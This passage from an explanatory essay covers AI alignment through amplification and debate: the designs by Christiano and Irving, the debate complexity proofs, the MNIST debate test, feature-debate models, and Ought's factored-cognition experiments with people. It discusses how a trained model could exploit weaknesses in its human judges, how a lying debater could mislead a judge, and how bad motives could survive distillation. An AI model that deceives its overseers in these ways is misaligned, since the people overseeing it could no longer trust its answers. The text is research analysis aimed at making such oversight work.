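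The two versions differ little when a question has one correct answer, as σ⁸(1) does. They differ more on open-ended work, such as designing a transit system. Training a model by imitation would require the person and their assistants to design a system themselves. With reward, they only have to judge a design that X has produced, which is often easier, and X might find designs that the group would never have thought of.

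Training X with reward instead of imitation also makes occasional failures less harmful. If one in a hundred judgments goes badly wrong, imitation gives X a bad example to copy with each failure. With ratings from 0 to 1, the same failures raise a terrible answer's average reward by at most about 0.01, so X still does better by avoiding it.

The disadvantage of using reward is that X is rewarded for any answer that looks good to the judges, including one that exploits a consistent weakness in their judgment. This is the same problem as the robot hand that only appeared to grasp the object. A perfect imitator of a trustworthy person would have no such incentive, but Christiano did not think perfect imitation was realistic. In a comment included in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer by an outside writer, he said that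 his preferred form of distillation was maximising the overseer's approval, and that the overseer would have to be a person working with AI assistants, since a person alone would not understand what the model was doing at all. The safety of this version therefore depends on the group being better at judging than X is at misleading it.

### Can hard tasks be split up?

For the method to work, a person with several copies of X must be able to do better than one copy of X. Christiano and colleagues illustrated how this might work by comparing two transit designs. The person asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. Estimating the construction cost splits again into finding similar projects, estimating what they cost and working out how this one differs.

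One objection is that some understanding takes a long time to build and cannot be divided among people. Christiano himself had described a hard case in which people who have never encountered calculus must write a good textbook on general relativity, with each person working for only one day. It may be that none of them could learn the theory in that time. The understanding would have to be spread over many people, each holding a fragment, who somehow still write sentences that explain the theory correctly.

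Christiano and colleagues replied that the requirement is weaker than it looks. The collaboration may be very inefficient, because even if ten copies of X do only 10% better than one, their answer is still better to learn from. The copies can work one after another, so the task need not allow parallel work. Human organisations often outperform individuals even though they have to manage their members' careers and rival interests, which the copies don't have.

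The argument about inefficiency holds for a single round, but it does not show that the rounds add up to a large improvement. If each round brought half the improvement of the previous one, X would never gain more than twice what it gained in the first. The comparison with organisations is also imperfect. An engineer in a company can spend years learning a subject and usually knows what the project is for, while a person in a factored cognition tree may have 15 minutes and know neither the subject nor the purpose. Christiano agreed that the dispute was about how far intellectual work can be split up, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and his critics would predict different results.

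### Do errors compound?

Errors can start in many places in a large tree. Suppose an answer depends on ten subanswers, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The answer then has nearly a 10% chance of being wrong. If an answer in the next round depends on ten answers of that quality, it will be wrong more often than not.

Christiano called his remedy reliability amplification. Several copies of X work on the same subquestion, discuss it and vote. If three copies each fail independently 1% of the time, at least two fail together about 0.03% of the time, and an answer that depends on ten such votes has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The extra checking takes time that could have gone into harder questions, so reliability has to improve faster than each round of amplification reduces it. Christiano thought this was plausible but not certain, and wrote that cascading failures might otherwise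 be fatal to the approach.

Voting works best when the correct copies agree. But three good essays on the same subject may have little in common, so the copies have to recognise each other's work as good and settle on a shared plan. Voting also doesn't help when a question misleads every copy in the same way, so Christiano proposed security amplification to deal with such questions. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* explains that the system breaks up its input so that each copy sees only a small, simple piece. The hope is that harmful inputs are complicated, and that no copy will see enough of one to be affected. But the less each copy sees, the more the method depends on the factored cognition hypothesis.

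In a comment on the same explainer, Christiano said he was mainly trying to prevent intentional catastrophes with these remedies, not every catastrophic mistake. He worried most about the small chance that one copy would stop trying to help and that later versions of X would learn from it.

### Does training preserve alignment?

Even if the answers are good, the process must keep X trying to do what the person wants. A MIRI researcher doubted that good intentions would survive when people work together in this way. If thousands of people each carry out a small step and no one understands the whole, they are like clerks running a computer program by hand. The program could be doing something terrible despite the clerks' good intentions, because none of them could tell.

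Christiano replied that a system becomes misaligned because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak models that did no harmful optimisation, combine them in ways that introduced none, and repeat. He said he was not assuming that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He agreed that a group of aligned agents could carry out a harmful search without realising it, and that amplification would fail if such searches were the only way to gain greater ability.

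Distillation raises a separate difficulty because it trains X to give answers like those of Amplifyᴴ(X), but not to reach them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues considered this flexibility essential, because solving a problem as a whole is often much more efficient than solving it piece by piece. But it also means that steps approved by people can produce a model whose own steps no one has approved. Ought's 2022 *Factored Cognition* tutorial distinguishes systems in which people directly supervise the reasoning from those in which they supervise only the final result. The distilled X seems closer to the second kind, even though the amplified system it learned from resembles the first.

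Distillation has since become very good at transferring ability. According to Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, developers can cheaply reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training a weaker model on its outputs. The article discusses using this to remove misalignment, in the hope that the new model will learn the old one's skills but not its bad motives. Amplification needs good motives to transfer along with the skills. If skills can transfer without motives, the new model's good performance is not enough to show that it also has good motives.

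Christiano proposed having the amplified system supervise the training as well as provide the answers. The system should be more capable than the model it is training, since it consists of a person and several copies of the previous version. Each version is only slightly more capable than the last, so the supervisor would never face a model far beyond it. The supervisor would also need a way to look inside the new model to find out why it gave an answer, and further training would have to search for rare situations in which the model might behave badly. Christiano regarded both oversight and reliability in rare situations as hard unsolved problems, and said proof that either was impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed.

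## How does debate work, and what did its first test show?

Debate grew out of a worry about amplification. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had feared splitting up questions would be too inefficient to compete with unsafe ways of building AI. He had also considered training one model to answer a question, another to explain the answer to a person, and another to explain the explanation, but this chain had no clear end. The success of DeepMind's AlphaGo suggested a simpler arrangement, in which the second model looks for flaws in the answer and the next looks for flaws in the criticism. The models are then playing a competitive game, which machine learning had just become very good at.

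### The rules

Irving and colleagues proposed a game in which two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The winner scores 1 and the loser −1, which makes the game zero-sum.

Unlike lawyers or competitive debaters, Alice and Bob choose what to argue for, and they may both give the same answer. If honesty is the winning strategy, strong debaters should often agree.

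The model trains by self-play, taking both sides of the debate with the game's score as its reward. This keeps the two sides about equally strong, which matters because a much stronger Alice might get away with lies that Bob couldn't refute. A reward model trained on people's verdicts judges most of the games.

Debate mainly provides a training signal. After training, the system can skip the debate and give its opening answer, since it has learned to open with answers that would survive one. A transcript in which Alice wins is weaker evidence that she is right. Barnes told AXRP that such a win is evidence only if the opponent played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms.

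The same game can handle answers that are too long for anyone to check in full. In Irving's example, each debater writes a 300-page book and they debate which is better. If Alice has hidden a malicious argument in the middle of hers, Bob only needs to point to that passage. The best opening move is therefore to write a book without such a passage.

### How one argument can stand for many

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge hadn't thought of. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice doesn't expect any reply to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins.

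The debaters didn't mention beaches, jet lag or the cost of flights. Everything they could have said forms a tree that branches at each turn into all the possible replies. The full case for Bali is the whole tree, which is far too big to read, and a debate follows one path through it. But Alice picked the objection she thought most likely to win. If it fails, a judge who trusts her skill can infer that her other objections would have failed too. Similarly, an amateur can compare two Go professionals by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

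This works only if the debaters stick to their claims. If Alice answered the case for Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. Bob also needs to refute only one of Alice's several points to win. Otherwise she could hide a false claim among true ones, and the debate would have to cover them all. Irving and colleagues recognised that judges might find this rule unnatural and that it suits some arguments badly. When a case rests on many weak pieces of evidence, the debaters would have to state how confident they are in each, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated.

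All of this depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, the best strategy for both sides would be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, self-play would find this strategy, and the resulting system would be about as capable as one trained without safety measures. They did not prove any of this. Whether the claim holds depends on the judge and the subject, and they treated it as a question for experiments.

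### What the mathematics establishes

They did prove a result about how hard a yes-or-no question *q* a judge can settle with the debaters' help in an idealised version of the game. This version replaces the human judge with a computer program, H, that never makes a mistake but can do only a modest amount of work. H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

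In the table, Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. The symbol ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements before the verdict | The answer is yes when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(*q*) | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| Two, by Alice and then Bob | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number *n*, alternating | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ … H(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, …) | ΣₙP |
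| A number that grows polynomially with the length of *q* | The same, with more turns | PSPACE |

With no debaters, H can solve only the problems in P. One statement from Alice extends this to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. A route through 100 cities that is shorter than a given length may be very hard to find, but if Alice supplies one, H only has to add up the distances.

Once Bob can reply, Alice wins only if she can say something that stands up to every possible reply. His reply lets the judge decide problems one level higher in what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy, and each further statement raises the judge another level. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate can solve the problems in PSPACE, which are those a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect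 play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on an older theorem, that any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula like the one in the table's last row, with a quick check at the end. The formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win, meaning that she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has another statement, and so on until H says yes. Complexity theorists had studied such contests long before anyone applied them to AI safety. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the idea to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981 and by Feige and Kilian in 1997.

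Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a big question. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 and must split that count between the two halves of the range. She says 15 up to 50 and 11 above 50. There are only 10 above 50, so Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split her 11 in the same way. Her two numbers must add up to the count she is splitting, so at least one is wrong each time, and Bob picks a wrong one. After six splits, she could be left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge, who has only had to add until now, checks that number and finds that it is 7 times 13. Doubling the range would add only about one more split.

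Bob could catch the lie because he knew the correct count for every part of the range, which would take an impossible amount of computation for very large ranges. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Later work on obfuscated arguments showed how much the result depends on this assumption, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* calls it too strong. The theorem also assumes a judge who is limited but makes no errors. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy. It supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a judge's limited capacity doesn't by itself put hard questions out of reach.

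Reaching a large complexity class is a weak reason to prefer debate anyway. Irving's 2019 slides pointed out that, with more elaborate protocols, a single AI answering a judge's questions can also reach PSPACE, and two AIs can reach a still larger class. But those protocols translate a sensible question into strange algebra, and a system that had learned to play Go on ordinary boards would presumably play badly after such a translation. Irving preferred debate because its proof is direct, with the debaters arguing about the question itself.

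Direct debate handles some easy questions badly, however. Establishing the average height of everyone on Earth by repeatedly halving the population, as with the primes, takes about 33 steps. Irving's solution was to add a random choice to the game. Alice states an average, the game picks a person at random, and she loses points according to the square of the difference between her number and that person's height, so her best strategy is to state the true average. He had no good solution for judgments based on long experience, such as a forecaster's feeling that it will rain. Ordinary machine learning is very good at such judgments, so a method that can't use them may not be competitive.

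Research on the idealised game has continued. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation built from a million elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read about 23 bits, most of which identify the step to check. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also treats human judgment as a resource to consult as rarely as possible. Both papers argue that debate could save people's time, but they model human judgment as something that gives definite answers on request.

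### The test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge had to identify the digit from only the few pixels the debaters revealed. The researchers used the debaters' greater knowledge of the image as a substitute for greater intelligence.

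The judge was a neural network trained to recognise the digit in an image from four or six pixels, chosen at random from the digit itself rather than the background. The researchers then stopped training the judge and made one debater argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. If the honest debater wins even when its opponent is made to lie, debaters who are free to choose their answer should choose the correct one.

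In the main version, each debater named a digit at the start, and the two then took turns revealing pixels. The judge compared only its scores for those two digits. To be counted as winning on an image, the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about it. In a harder version, the liar did not have to commit to a digit and won if the judge's best guess was any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar commits to a digit | Honest wins, liar does not commit |
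|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

Debate made the judge much more accurate, even though a liar chose half the pixels. Irving and colleagues explained that a picture probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. In one example, the liar reveals the curve at the bottom of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the honest debater replies with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

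The first two columns of percentages measure slightly different things. With random pixels, the judge has to choose among ten digits from a single set of pixels. When the liar commits, the honest debater can choose different pixels to answer each lie. The version without commitment is a closer comparison, because one set of pixels has to rule out every wrong digit. In that version, the gain with six pixels was 15 percentage points, about half the gain with commitment. The difference between the two versions is a useful result because the theory also depends on debaters being unable to change their claims.

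Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected that this was because their rules let debaters reveal only parts of the digit. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is the gap where the 8 would have a stroke, and the debaters could not point to a gap. An honest debater can lose when the rules exclude the evidence that would settle the question.

The debaters chose pixels by tree search, trying 10,000 continuations for each move and checking the results against the actual judge. This made the test demanding in one respect, because the liar could look for weaknesses specific to that classifier, yet it usually still lost. Because the debaters relied on search and learned nothing, the experiment provides no evidence about whether self-play would teach a model to debate well.

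The experiment provides even less evidence about people. The lying debater could mislead the judge only by choosing which real pixels to reveal. The judge, a classifier, didn't have to follow an argument or notice a contradiction, and it had no stake in which digit was correct. People have to follow arguments and notice contradictions, which they often do badly, and they may have a stake in the answer. Irving and colleagues were particularly concerned about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. The experiment shows that competition can improve a weak judge's verdict when the evidence is trustworthy. That was a reason to go on to test debate with people, and the researchers called the experiment preliminary.

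### When does truth win?

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the digit game into a mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for some quantity that depends on them. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals one feature per round. The judge starts with accurate beliefs about the probability of each possible world and updates them correctly on the revealed features, but doesn't account for the debaters choosing those features strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

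If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the honest debater wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant alone. With just one more feature than rounds, the judge can end up as wrong as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if eleven unlikely things have all happened, and they have. In ten rounds, the honest debater can establish ten of them. If the liar avoids mentioning the eleventh, the judge still thinks the claim is almost certainly false.

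On other questions, such as whether an even or odd number of features equal 1, a single missing feature can reverse the answer. The judge either learns nothing until the end or, with different starting beliefs, switches confidently from one side to the other after each statement.

A liar can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The honest debater then has to use a round to give the solution. The passport exchange is an example. A liar with enough such objections could keep an honest opponent busy until the judge ran out of patience.

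Debates are better behaved when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. Each piece then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a yes, which is the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. Each debater's best strategy is to reveal the strongest evidence for their side, and after *N* rounds the judge arrives at

$$\text{log-odds} = p_0 + \mathrm{Ev}_N^{\uparrow} - \mathrm{Ev}_N^{\downarrow}$$

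where *p*₀ is the starting value and the other terms are the total strength of the best *N* pieces for yes and for no. The remaining error depends on what each side had no time to reveal, and it can still be large. Suppose the judge starts undecided, there are three pieces of strength 2 for yes, and there are twenty of strength 1 for no. All the evidence together points overwhelmingly to no. After three rounds the total is 6 − 3 = 3, and the judge is 95% sure of yes.

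Kovařík and Carey also suggested that if the outcome depends heavily on who speaks last, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. The digit experiment fits this. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest side won 81.5% of games when the liar went first but only 67.4% when the liar went second. When the liar had to commit, the gap shrank to three points and accuracy was higher. But a small gap is only weak evidence that a debate tracks the truth, because the judge can be wrong whoever speaks last, as in the example of the eleven unlikely things.

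These failures depend heavily on the model's restriction that debaters can reveal features but cannot make general claims about them. In the game that Irving and colleagues had in mind, the honest debater could assert that all eleven things had happened and challenge the liar to name one that had not. Repeated halving could settle the question about even and odd numbers, as with the count of primes. Kovařík and Carey expected high-level claims of this kind to be critical to debate's success. Their model is best read as an account of what goes wrong when an honest debater has to build a case piece by piece and cannot force the opponent to say which piece is false.

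### How debate compares with amplification

In complexity theory, the class PSPACE can be described as the problems solvable by playing a competitive game of polynomial length or, equivalently, as those solvable by splitting a question into subquestions to a polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the first description and amplification to the second, so in the ideal case they can settle the same questions.

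Debate and amplification use similar trees. Amplification combines all the subanswers to a question, while debate has Bob attack whichever of Alice's subanswers is most likely to be false. If a strong opponent can never find a false subanswer, all of them should be true.

In practice, debate differs from amplification mainly in who decides what to ask. In standard amplification, a person decides, and Irving doubted that people could learn to split questions into parts reliably without leaving something out. In the CV example, an employer who never suspected bias would not think to ask about the applicant's name, but a debater could raise it.

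Debate can also search many options in fewer steps than amplification. To find the best of 1,000 possible destinations, a debate needs only two statements. Alice names a destination, and Bob wins if he can name a better one. Amplification needs about ten levels of subquestions if the person can only compare pairs. In general, a debate with *n* steps can solve problems at the *n*th level of the polynomial hierarchy, while amplification with a fixed number of steps can solve only problems in P.

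Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought were more optimistic about amplification. They thought a person could start with a question about method, such as how best to choose a holiday. Irving found this messy and preferred to keep people's reasoning as simple and concrete as possible.

Debate saves steps by relying on the debaters' strength. If Alice says that there are no black swans, Bob's failure to produce one is good evidence only if he would have found one had it existed. Amplification doesn't need an opponent with that ability. When it trains purely by imitation, it also stays closer to what people do, whereas a debater learns to do whatever wins. Irving counted this in amplification's favour, although he wasn't sure that imitation alone would be enough.

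None of these differences is fixed. Designers can make amplification's questioner more like a debater by training it to expose inconsistencies, or they can train debaters partly on human examples. The two methods are probably best seen as variations on one idea. Their main shared assumption is that people can recognise a sound argument when an AI helps them find the weak points.

### How good does the judge have to be?

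Irving and colleagues tested that assumption with a difficult example. Bob presents a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. They argue until their disagreement narrows to a single inference, which the judge must check without knowing what many of its terms mean. Alice can't keep moving her objection, because she has said where the first mistake is. But nobody knew whether people could check such inferences reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looked logical.

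Irving conjectured that debate has a threshold. If the judge is good enough, debate can align systems much more capable than the judge, perhaps all the way to superintelligence. If not, it makes no progress or ends in disaster. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to be corrected becomes less biased, because an honest debater can point the bias out. But a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed rewards debaters for confirming it, and training makes them better at it.

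Majority voting has a threshold of this kind. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. One can calculate that the threshold for voting is 50%. Irving had tried to derive a threshold for debate from models of game trees but had not found a version that satisfied him.

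He thought the complexity results slightly supported the conjecture. In the idealised game, a judge who can carry out simple checks is enough to reach all of PSPACE. But that judge never makes mistakes, and the conjecture is about judges who do. *Towards formalizing universality* raises a related possibility, that what debate and amplification can achieve may depend on whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding.

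Irving also suspected that people are close to the threshold, and he offered a historical explanation for what would otherwise be quite a coincidence. Life evolved for about four billion years without producing a technological civilisation, and then humans took over the world in roughly the last 70,000 years. Perhaps this happened as soon as a species could reason well enough for its members to build on one another's thinking. If debate needs a similar level of ability, we should expect to be only just above it.

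This argument is ingenious but weak evidence. It rests on a single case, and language or larger populations might explain the takeover equally well. It doesn't show that founding a civilisation takes the same ability as judging debates between superhuman AIs. It also covers only reasoning, while Irving's threshold was for reasoning and morality together. He called the conjecture "mostly an educated guess", which Christiano shared. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that the middle ground between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them.

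A high threshold would also cause trouble during training. The reward model has to imitate the human judge before the debaters can learn from it. If judging well takes roughly human-level intelligence, developers would need an aligned system of that level to begin training, and building such a system is the problem debate was supposed to solve. Irving hoped that checking whether one statement follows from another would be much easier than reasoning at length, but he regarded the question as unresolved.

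He proposed an experiment to measure the margin of safety. Researchers would choose a subject where they knew the truth, pay debaters more for a successful lie than for an honest win, and raise the premium until honest arguments started to lose. At first, people would have to act as both the debaters and the judge.

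## What happened when people tried these methods on each other?

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in February 2019, Irving and Askell argued for testing debate with people in place of machines. Debate depends on how well machines learn to argue and how well people judge what they read. Experiments with machines were still limited to simple tasks such as recognising digits, which might never reveal weaknesses in human judgment. Two people can instead play the debaters while a third plays the judge, which requires expertise in studying people but no machine learning. Researchers who design computer interfaces already used a similar method, the "Wizard of Oz" study, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that doesn't exist yet.

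The experiment tests whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. This is hard to establish because people may not debate well enough to show which strategy wins. Among beginners, honesty may win only because nobody has learned to lie well. Experts in a subject have usually practiced only telling the truth about it, and some people give themselves away by hesitating when they lie. Irving and Askell worried most that an experiment would make a scheme look safe when it isn't. They thought a failure would be easier to believe, because they expected alignment to get harder as AI improved.

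Good questions are also hard to find. The experimenters must know the right answer while the judge does not, and a wrong answer has to sound plausible. The full argument should be too long to fit in the debate, but the judge must be able to check some part of it.

Irving and Askell had tried a game that met most of these conditions. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about which it was. They could draw rectangles on the judge's blank screen and make claims about what was inside them, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could spoil the game by giving each player 15 seconds to list details of the picture, because a human liar can't invent consistent details that fast, though an AI might. Irving and Askell therefore held off on a full experiment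 until they had help with its design.

They also described informal debates among experts at OpenAI, with laypeople as judges. In one, about whether two classes of computing problems are probably the same, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so nobody corrected the mistake. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout.

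That debate was about whether a quantum computer could quickly solve a famous class of logic puzzles. The liar described an algorithm, and the honest debater insisted on knowing exactly what one step did. The step moved a small amount from one number, called an amplitude, to another. The squares of the amplitudes are probabilities, so they have to add up to 1. Amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 follow this rule, but moving 0.1 from the second to the first gives 0.7 and 0.7, whose squares add up to 0.98. The honest debater quoted one sentence from Wikipedia to establish the rule, and every judge picked the right side. The debate illustrates how a narrow disagreement can settle a question the judge doesn't understand, but it was only one debate, among colleagues.

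If ordinary judges weren't good enough, Irving and Askell hoped to find or train better ones, since the judges didn't need to be typical of people in general. They had in mind the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which found that some amateurs consistently outperformed professionals and that a brief course in probability improved people's forecasts for a year or more.

### Two organisations

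Ought, the nonprofit behind the factored cognition thought experiment, was already testing amplification on people. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, had founded it, and Christiano and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy funded its early work. Christiano was on its board by May 2018, when it gave a talk on factored cognition. He also contributed $900,000 of the $3.8 million in donations that Ought announced in February 2020 (Ought, 2020).

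The two organisations also shared people and advice. OpenAI staff took part in Ought's first sessions. In its October 2019 update, Ought thanked Barnes and Ouyang for regular feedback on its experiments, and Jeff Wu, another member of Reflection, for help with the language model GPT-2. Erol Akbaba, who devised a strategy for Ought's judges, was also a contractor in OpenAI's debates. But each organisation chose its own questions and rules, and their reports describe separate experiments.

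### Splitting up the work

In late 2018, Ought held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. In six of them, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each participant saw one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds, so nobody had time to take in the whole problem. They could answer the question or write subquestions for other people.

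A question that takes one reader five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the participants finished only a few. Slowness alone is not strong evidence against amplification, because a trained model would eventually answer whole branches of the tree at once, but it made the experiments hard to run. Ought therefore planned to let some participants, called oracles, see everything and answer the subquestions that would reveal least about whether the method worked. It also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how much text each person could read and write. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

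A second project replaced the tree of questions with a relay, an idea from Buck Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the amplification paper. Each volunteer worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next person. Ought signed up 98 people, who made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four.

The score sounds worse than it is. Each puzzle got about seven turns on average, or 70 minutes of work, and one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts. Some volunteers could not have solved the puzzles under any conditions, so Ought could not tell how many of the failures came from splitting up the work.

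In the longest chain, 41 players in a row failed to fix a one-line bug, which was hard to find in ten minutes in a program that size. Some players spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document. Players made the most progress when an earlier player had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The factored cognition hypothesis requires people to be good at creating such jobs, but players typically needed several turns before they stopped trying to solve as much as possible themselves and started preparing work for the next person.

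### From doing the work to checking it

In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation, which divides up the work of checking an expert's answer rather than producing it. In the simplest example, people decided which of two suggested answers was better instead of listing the nouns in a sentence themselves.

One reason for the change was that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a completed Sudoku. Another was that if an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, there is no point in having a crowd rebuild them from small pieces. The change also suited machine learning. A model that can't copy people exactly needs information about how bad a slightly different answer would be, which a demonstration doesn't provide. A judgment of which of two answers is better can serve as a reward. Ought had moved from the form of amplification that trains by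 imitation to the form that trains by reward.

In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question such as what an album reviewer thought of the record, but could read only part of the review, at most 650 characters. Two experts had read all of it. One gave an honest answer, and the other gave a wrong answer meant to sound right. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started the same game again, with two rival answers and a new judge, until some judge felt able to decide without asking more. The experts could lie about everything except the wording and position of quotations.

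As in the digit game, limiting what the judge could see simulated a lack of intelligence. Ought reported that more than 60 people were soon contributing over 150 hours a week in total.

The trees still grew too large. One involved 22 people, 195 assignments and 42 subquestions, and had not reached a verdict after more than two months. Ought then introduced a version in which the two experts agreed on the most interesting branch and explored only that one, accepting each other's answers everywhere else. This made the game much more like debate, which also follows a single path and relies on skilled opponents to choose it.

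Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people competed, but the participants mostly found tactics that suited album reviews and these rules. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested that judges should always begin by asking the experts which procedure to use. Akbaba's strategy was to divide each answer into separate claims and ask for evidence on each. Ought thought these ideas were promising, but that none was enough alone. Even careful participants sometimes misread things, and a single mistake could let the malicious expert win, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and having them vote. By October, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably find the honest answer.

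### Can strangers check an argument one step at a time?

For its next study, published in January 2020, Ought simplified the task so that judges no longer had to think of questions. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and wrote a short argument for the claim. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Different people then judged each step without seeing the review or the other steps, whereas the judge in a debate usually reads the whole exchange.

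Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, people saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on several subclaims, each with its own quotations. One judge might decide whether a quotation supported a subclaim, while another decided whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. Ought collected arguments about 51 reviews. For 49 of them, it had at least four judgments on every step, 2,722 judgments in total.

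People gave each step a probability, so the researchers needed a rule for turning many probabilities into one verdict. Their rule used a percentile, which determined how much weight the most sceptical judges carried, and a threshold that every step had to pass, since an argument is only as good as its weakest step. For each depth, they chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

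| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Accuracy rose from 0.55 to 0.69, mainly by rejecting claims. At depth 2, the method rejected nearly all the false claims but also more than half of the true ones. Under the chosen settings, one judge rating one step below about 23% was enough to reject a claim. A rule that rejected everything would have scored 0.51.

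Ought also picked these settings after seeing the data, which makes the result look better than it should. When it used the median judgment and a threshold of 75% instead, accuracy at depth 2 was only 55%. Even if Ought had fixed the settings in advance, 34 correct verdicts out of 49 would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to 80%. The difference between depths 1 and 2 is too small to mean anything. That comparison mattered most because the theory predicts that longer arguments, with more people checking them, will let weak judges settle harder questions.

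Judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. The average probability they assigned to most steps was above 50%, even when the claim was false.

The errors show how a false claim can survive when each person sees only part of the text. One claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer was being rude about adults, one of whom had graduated from college. Anyone who read the whole review would know this, but the evidence was scattered and the rebuttals could use only 200 characters of direct quotation. In another case, the subclaims established that a reviewer was glad a film banned in China was reaching audiences, and that the film made political statements. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad the political statements were spreading, but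 the reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. None of the subclaims supported that step, and the second expert couldn't point this out because a quotation can't show that something is missing. Irving and colleagues had met the same limitation in the digit game, where debaters could not point to a gap in a 5.

Some true claims were rejected because the evidence was spread too thinly. A reviewer can make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases. But roughly two-thirds of the rejected true claims also involved mistakes by the people who built the arguments, which better quality control might have prevented.

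The researchers listed further flaws in the study. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote both the claims and the arguments, and were told to choose claims that suited depth 2. Some judges saw several steps of the same argument. Those who judged main claims at depth 2 could read more text than anyone at depth 1, which should have favoured the deeper trees. The study is good evidence that isolated strangers can catch some bad arguments, but it provides almost no evidence that adding layers makes them better at it.

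### Is a tree of people just a bureaucracy?

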